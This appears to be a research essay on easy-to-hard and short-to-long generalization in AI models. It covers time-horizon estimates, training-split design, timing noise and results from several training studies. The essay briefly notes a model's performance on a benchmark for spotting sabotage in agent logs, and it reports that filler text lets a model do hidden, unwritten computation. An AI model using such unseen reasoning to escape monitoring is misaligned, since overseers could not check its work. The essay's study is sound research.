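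The estimate for Astra is uncertain. The model got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the collection has few long tasks. The success curve was so flat that the data alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. That lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes. A reader objected that nothing in the data justified the assumption. The researchers replied that it would be very surprising if Astra succeeded at such long tasks without reasoning, and that other reasonable choices gave horizons between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours.

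The results on single benchmarks vary far more than that. Astra's horizon was 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle in which each entry restricts the others, and 1.5 minutes on sudoku. It was 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage in records of an AI agent's actions. Most people have to solve puzzles like KenKen through a sequence of dependent steps, while an experienced reviewer may read a lot and then recognise something suspicious immediately. Astra can handle some tasks with dependent steps, though, since it also followed chains of up to ten linked facts without an error.

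Extra text gave Astra more room to compute before it answered, which improved its accuracy on some tests even though the text contained no reasoning. The researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question. This raised accuracy from 77% to about 89% on competition mathematics and by about 4 percentage points on graduate-level science questions. On a test of strategic choices, adding just ten numbers lowered accuracy by 14 points. A model can apparently carry out some hidden steps without writing anything down, and how many depends on the length of the question as well as on the task.

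## Using human time to split training and test tasks

A developer who has plenty of short tasks may hope that an AI model trained on them will also succeed at long ones. To test this, researchers can sort tasks by human completion time, train a model on the short ones and test it on the long ones. The training studies described below all sorted tasks by other measures instead (school grades, problem ratings, step counts or the success rates of AI models), so their results can only suggest how a time-based study would turn out.

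### Designing the study

Suppose researchers have several hundred software tasks that take people between 4 minutes and 16 hours. They split the tasks at one hour and prepare three versions of the same AI model. One gets no extra training, one trains on tasks under an hour, and one trains on tasks over an hour. All three then attempt long tasks that none of them has seen.

Hase and colleagues gave the formula for comparing the three scores. Adapted to time, it is:

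share of the gap recovered = (S − U) / (L − U)

U is the untrained version's score on the long tasks, S is the score on the same tasks after training on short ones, and L is the score after training on long ones. If U is 20%, S is 32% and L is 36%, training on long tasks adds 16 points and training on short tasks adds 12, which recovers 75% of the gap between U and L. A share of 0% means that training on short tasks did not help, and 100% means that it helped as much as training on long ones.

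The share is very sensitive to chance when the gap is small. With 100 test tasks, a measured L of 36% could easily be off by four points. If the true value were 40%, training on the short tasks would have recovered only 60% of the gap, and if it were 32%, it would have recovered all of it. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* does not calculate a share, because some of its models did better after training on easy problems alone than after training on every level. Reporting the three scores along with the share avoids most of the confusion.

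The two training groups also have to be comparable in size, which can reasonably be measured by number of tasks or by hours of human work. A hundred 15-minute tasks represent 25 hours of work, while a hundred 4-hour tasks represent 400. Hase and colleagues used the same number of examples for both groups, 160 in most of their training runs. They also tried a fixed budget in which hard examples cost twice as much as easy ones, and easy examples gave the better result more often than not. If people have to write or check the solutions in a time-based study, a 4-hour task could cost 16 times as much as a 15-minute one, which strengthens the case for short tasks.

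The cut-off has to separate tasks that differ in how hard they are for AI. On METR's suite, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a cut-off at 8 minutes would put many tasks of about equal difficulty on opposite sides. Other difficulty labels can have the same problem. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) compared the labels in several collections of command-line tasks with how often AI agents passed. In the synthetic collections, the pass rate dropped mainly at the hardest level, which contained few tasks. Before any training, researchers can check that the model does clearly worse on the long group.

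Researchers should sort tasks by how long people take to complete them, not by the length of the AI's runs. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. Sorting by run length would therefore put some short tasks in the long group just because the AI was bad at them.

Researchers also have to decide whether to split task families between training and test. METR's crossword family contains puzzles of several sizes, so a cut-off could put small puzzles in training and large ones in the test. The study would then measure whether the model can do longer versions of tasks it has practised. Keeping each family entirely on one side would measure whether the model can do longer tasks of an unfamiliar kind, which is a much stricter test.

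### Timing errors near the cut-off

Human times are noisy enough to put many tasks in the wrong group. With the error sizes that METR measured, these are the chances that a task ends up on the wrong side of a one-hour cut-off:

| True length | One estimate | One baseline | Four baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes or 2 hours | 25% | 19% | 4% |
| 15 minutes or 4 hours | 9% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
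| 7.5 minutes or 8 hours | 2% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |

If the tasks are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale from 4 minutes to 16 hours and each has one baseline, about 11% of the tasks in the short group really take over an hour, and about 11% of those in the long group really take less.

These mistakes usually make short-to-long transfer look better than it is, because the version trained on short tasks gets some practice on long ones and the long test includes some short tasks. Suppose that on truly long tasks, the untrained version scores 20%, the version trained on short tasks scores 28%, and the version trained on long tasks scores 40%. Short training then recovers 40% of the gap between the untrained version and the one trained on long tasks. Suppose also that on truly short tasks, the untrained version scores 60% and both trained versions score 80%. If 11% of the tasks in the long test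 are really short, the measured share rises to 47%, even if the training groups contain no mistakes.

Leaving a gap between the groups removes most of the errors. If the researchers train only on tasks recorded as under 30 minutes and test only on tasks recorded as over 2 hours, the share of training tasks that really take over an hour falls from 11% to about 4%, but they lose a quarter of their tasks. Limits of 15 minutes and 4 hours would reduce the share to under 1%, but they would lose half the tasks. Hase and colleagues left a similar gap. For question length, for example, they set the limits at the 30th and 70th percentiles and dropped everything in between.

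A gap also makes the test harder, because it puts the training tasks further from the test tasks. When Hase and colleagues tested models on college science and mathematics questions, training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the performance gap, and training on third-grade questions recovered 57%. If the share recovered falls after the gap between training and test tasks is widened, the cause could therefore be either cleaner groups or the greater distance between them. Extra baselines for the tasks near the cut-off avoid this ambiguity. Four baselines per task would halve the 11% without removing any tasks.

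### Results with other measures of difficulty

Hase and colleagues got their large shares, usually between 70% and 100%, with very little training. Some of their models had only eight or ten worked examples in the prompt. They concluded that easy examples bring out knowledge a model already has, rather than teaching it new skills. If so, we can learn little from the result about training meant to teach a model something new.

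*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* used the five difficulty levels that come with MATH, a collection of competition problems, instead of measuring human time. It counted levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. On a test of all five levels, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 35.4% when trained on one set of written solutions to problems from every level, and 32.2% when trained only on the easy ones from that set.

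The main proposal in that work was to train a second model to grade solutions to easy problems, then use its grades to train the first model on both easy and hard problems. With the better of two sets of training data, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's overall score from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the previous record of 33.0% for comparable methods. Most of the gain came on the easy problems, where the score rose from 44.1% to 53.8%, while on the hard ones it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%. The grader's advantage on hard problems was clearer when it was used to pick the best of many solutions a model had already written.

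Kordi and colleagues challenged both results. They divided each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups by how difficult the tasks were for AI, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. On MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, models trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups, but the benefit faded quickly from the middle of the difficulty range onwards. On some benchmarks, training on tasks far from the test tasks in difficulty left models performing worse than with no training.

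The criticism of human difficulty ratings is based on their weak correlation with AI difficulty. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with AI difficulty on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but −0.08 on MATH. Most other human measures had little or no correlation. A "hard" group defined by such ratings therefore contains many questions that are easy for AI, just as errors in measuring completion time put short tasks in the long group.

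This criticism does not automatically apply to human completion time. Kordi and colleagues did not test that measure, and it predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks. They also could not calculate the share of the gap recovered, because they had no score for training and testing at the same level. Testing a model on its own training questions would not have been fair. Where no training helped much, as on the ARC science questions, there was hardly a gap to recover.

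A study of AI agents does allow the calculation. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents by reinforcement learning in five simulated environments, including an online shop and a household. They called a task easy or hard according to how often an untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in eight attempts. These are that model's scores on the hard tasks, with the share worked out from them:

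| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| SearchQA (answering from search results) | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |

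Much of this gain probably comes from learning how each environment works. Training in one environment raised the same model's scores there by 15 to 65 points, but changed its average score in the other four by −3 to +7 points. An agent that learns to use the shop's search page on easy purchases can use the same page on hard ones. A study that splits tasks by human time would probably show the same effect if it put short and long tasks from one family on opposite sides of the cut-off.

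Training on a range of difficulties often works better than training only on easy tasks or only on hard ones. Xi and colleagues usually got the best results by training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards. On TextCraft's hard tasks, this order gave a score of 64.0, compared with 57.3 after training on hard tasks alone. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports a related result for a method in which a model learns from a stronger model's feedback on its answers. Models trained only on grade-school problems or only on extremely hard ones generally did worse than models trained on a mixture.

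### From short problems to long chains

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, built a test in which only the length changes. They linked ordinary school problems from GSM8K so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10 for 50 minutes of work. A wallet costs ten times that amount, and its buyer turns out to be $5 short. The 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter. Someone writes a letter of that length to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year.

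The model they trained, Qwen-2.5-3B, could solve 83% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35%. Reinforcement learning on single problems hardly changed that. Training on gradually longer chains helped much more. The scores for five-problem chains are consistent with a test of 336 chains, which gives these counts:

| Longest chain in training | Five-problem chains solved | Share of the gap recovered |
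|---|---|---|
| No training | 12 | 0% |
| 1 problem | 13 | 5% |
| 2 problems | 21 | 43% |
| 3 problems | 29 | 81% |
| 4 problems | 31 | 90% |
| 5 problems | 33 | 100% |

Training on single problems therefore transferred hardly at all to chains of five, while training on chains of four transferred almost completely. The counts are small, and the versions trained on longer chains also trained for longer, although the single-problem version got as much computing time as the five-problem one. Still, a study with a single cut-off could report almost any share of transfer, depending on where it set the cut-off.

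The table uses training that gradually builds up to five-problem chains as the comparison. When the model trained only on five-problem chains, it solved 5 of the 336, fewer than it solved with no training. It almost never reached a right answer, so it rarely got a reward to learn from. Using that score as L in the formula would give a meaningless negative share. The long-trained version in a time-based study should therefore get the best training available for long tasks, which may include training on short tasks.

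Motwani and colleagues explain the results by splitting reliability into p, the model's success rate on single problems, and σ (sigma), its ability to keep track of earlier results. Each problem after the first multiplies the chance of success by both p and σ, so the chance for a two-problem chain is p × p × σ. With p at 0.83 and a two-problem success rate of 0.35, σ is about 0.51. Training on single problems raised p to 0.87 but left σ about the same, at 0.49. Training on chains of up to five problems raised p by a similar amount, to 0.86, but also raised σ to 0.79.

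One would expect this pattern if long chains need a skill that single problems don't teach. But σ could also be low because the substituted numbers are awkward and make the later problems harder than the originals. The formula would count the resulting errors as failures to keep track.

Training on chains also helped with harder mathematics. It raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 5.1% to 10.5%, while training on single problems raised it to 6.9%. The AIME has 30 questions a year over two sittings, so the gain from chains is about one and a half questions. AIME problems need ideas that school word problems don't contain, but they also need several steps in the right order. The extra successes may be on problems where the steps were the main obstacle.

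#### When the extra length is clutter

Long tasks can also defeat a model by giving it more to look at. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, trained small models to carry out a series of operations on tables, such as sorting rows or selecting columns. At each step the model saw all the tables made so far and two possible next operations, and it had to pick the right one and write the command for it. Ordinary software did the calculations. These are the results for the smallest model, with 20 test tasks at each length:

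| Training | 4 operations | 8 operations | 16 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks with 4 operations | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Tasks of the same length as the test | 20 | 20 | 17 |

Training on the shortest tasks recovered 25% of the gap at eight operations and none at sixteen, even though the model had practised every kind of choice these tasks required. Both training sets contained 800 operations, so the set with longer tasks did not provide more practice.

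Nie and colleagues then hid the contents of every table that the correct next operation did not need. The model trained on four operations now completed all 20 tasks with eight operations and 18 of the 20 with sixteen. The reduced display also gives a strong hint about what to do next, and it raised the score of a larger model with no training on these tasks from 0 to 16 out of 20.

Another comparison separated the effect of the display from that of task length. Three copies of the small model trained on sixteen-operation tasks with the reduced display. Each completed all 50 new tasks of that length with the reduced display but none with the full display. Length alone can't explain the failure, because the copies had trained on tasks of the same length. Chen and colleagues distinguish the number of steps a task requires from the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and a study of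 short-to-long transfer should try to vary these separately.

Evidence from less artificial tasks also suggests that some skills need long training examples. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) trained agents for command-line work on a stronger agent's records, with four different maximum record lengths. The agent trained with the shortest maximum solved 24 tasks at least once in eight attempts, but solved 15 of them only once or twice. Agents solved some tasks only after training on longer records. Successful runs on these tasks took 20 to 33 rounds of trial and adjustment, which short records rarely contain. Developers of agents for very long work have started to train them in stages of increasing length, as in *KLong* (2026), which raises the time limit from one stage to the next.

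### A two-by-two design

A time-based split can't tell whether a model has learned to keep going or to find harder ideas, because long tasks often require both. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, for instance, agents used no more than 150 steps in 20.8% of cases on tasks that take people under 30 minutes, and in none on tasks that take over two hours. To separate the two, researchers need tasks that vary in length and in their need for insight:

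| | Routine | Needs an insight |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | Rename files according to a written rule | Find the one unusual input that makes a short program fail |
| Over 4 hours | Set up a network from written instructions, each relying on the last | Find a faster method for a calculation that existing methods do too slowly |

The tasks in each row should take people about the same time. Otherwise, task length could explain a difference in AI results between the columns. Researchers also need a way to sort tasks into columns without looking at the AI results. They could time some baseliners working normally and others who are given the key idea at the start. A task belongs on the right if the idea cuts it from five hours to twenty minutes, and on the left if the idea saves almost no time.

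The model would train only on short routine tasks and then attempt new tasks from all four cells. For comparison, other versions would train on each of the remaining three cells. The shares of the gap recovered could then form several patterns:

| Long routine | Short insight | Long insight | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The training improved or brought out a general ability, and one scale of difficulty may be enough |
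| High | Low | Low | The model learned to do more of the same work, but not to find new ideas |
| Low | High | Low | The model can find the ideas but loses track, makes mistakes or gets confused by clutter on long tasks |
| High | High | Low | The model can handle length and insight separately but not together |
| Low | Low | Low | The training helped only with tasks like those it used |

A single figure for all long tasks would hide these differences. If 80% of the long test tasks were routine with a share of 90%, and the rest needed insight with a share of 10%, the overall share would be 74%, assuming long training helped equally on both kinds. That would look like strong easy-to-hard generalization, even though the model had gained little on the tasks that needed insight.

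*MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot-controlling agents, comes close to this design. It sorts tasks into five bands by the number of actions in an expert solution, from 10–15 to 66–90. It also distinguishes familiar task structures, new combinations of familiar rules, and a packaging scenario entirely absent from training. Researchers can therefore vary length and novelty separately, although the bands count actions instead of human time, and a new combination does not necessarily require an insight.

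### Harder instances, new combinations and new strategies

The training study that best separates more work from new ideas is in mathematics. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, wrote 40 programs that generate problems at graded levels of complexity, and used them for three kinds of test:

- **Harder instances** need the same method on a bigger problem. A model practises counting rectangles inside an octagon and then has to count them inside a twelve-sided figure.
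- **New combinations** need two skills that the model has practised only separately, such as finding common factors and solving polynomials.
- **New strategies** are needed when the practised method fails or becomes hopelessly slow. A model practises solving polynomials by trying likely fractions, then meets x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which needs a clever substitution.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each test. To test it on harder problems, they trained it on levels 1 and 2 and measured its gains on level 3, which were often large. On logic puzzles, its score rose by 61 points on levels 1 and 2 and by 53 on level 3. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. The benefit shrank at higher levels. On problems about greatest common factors, the score on level 3 rose from 6% to 10%, but the score on level 5 stayed at 3% even after training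 on levels 1 to 4.

The model improved much less on problems that combined skills in new ways. After training, it often scored over 69% on each separate skill, but it usually gained only about 6 points or less on problems that required both skills. It gained nothing on problems that combined common factors with polynomials.

On problems that needed a new strategy, scores stayed low, often at 0%. Scores on one set rose by 10 points, but Sun and colleagues read the model's solutions and found that it still used the old method, on variants simple enough for that method to work. On another set, about the rank of a matrix, the model scored 70% before training and 30 points lower afterward. Training had apparently made the model more likely to use a method that did not suit the new problems.

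These results resemble the second pattern in the two-by-two table, with good transfer to more work of the same kind and little to new ideas. But Sun and colleagues did not train a version of the model on problems that need the new strategies, so the size of the gap is unknown. Training on 1,000 of those problems might not have helped this model either. They also didn't time people, and some of the new-strategy problems may take people far longer than the harder instances. If so, the two sets of problems differed in length as well as in the insight they required. Results from a small 2025 model also can't show what the best current models would learn from the same training.

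*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found a similar contrast on tasks that don't require insight. Models trained on small planning problems improved on larger ones with nearly every training method, but the training gave almost no benefit or did harm when the same procedures appeared in a different form. Models may therefore find it much harder to generalize to a longer task that also looks different than to one that is only longer.

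### Is short-to-long transfer easy-to-hard generalization?

There is a good argument for treating task length and difficulty as the same. On METR's software tasks, AI fails more often as human time rises, so a model that trains on short tasks and succeeds on long ones has succeeded on harder tasks. Researchers studying easy-to-hard generalization already use the number of steps as one measure of difficulty, as Hase and colleagues did on GSM8K. Difficult problems also often require long chains of reasoning, which may be why training on chained school problems helped with the AIME.

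The argument against using a single measure of failure is that it combines obstacles that need different remedies. Nie and colleagues found that a model failed when a task took sixteen operations, even though the decisions were no harder, and that hiding irrelevant tables almost solved the problem. A similar change to the display would not give a model the substitution it needs for an unfamiliar polynomial. Sun and colleagues found large gains on bigger problems but almost none on problems that needed new strategies, which would be surprising if both depended on the same ability.

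Splitting tasks by human completion time may not suit a study of whether to trust AI on work that people can't check. A long routine task may be tedious to check, but people can usually check it one part at a time. A short argument that depends on an unfamiliar idea may take an expert only minutes to read and still be hard to judge. An AI's success on the routine task would be weak evidence that its training carries over to the argument.

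The experiments support distinguishing short-to-long transfer from easy-to-hard generalization, though not conclusively. Short-to-long transfer is one form of easy-to-hard generalization when the long tasks are shown to be harder for the AI model. Results for chained problems suggest that this transfer can be strong over small increases in length and almost absent over large ones. Such transfer doesn't show that a model can find ideas its training never required. A team that wants to claim both would need to match routine and insight tasks on human time, keep the display equally cluttered, and report the share of the gap recovered for each group.
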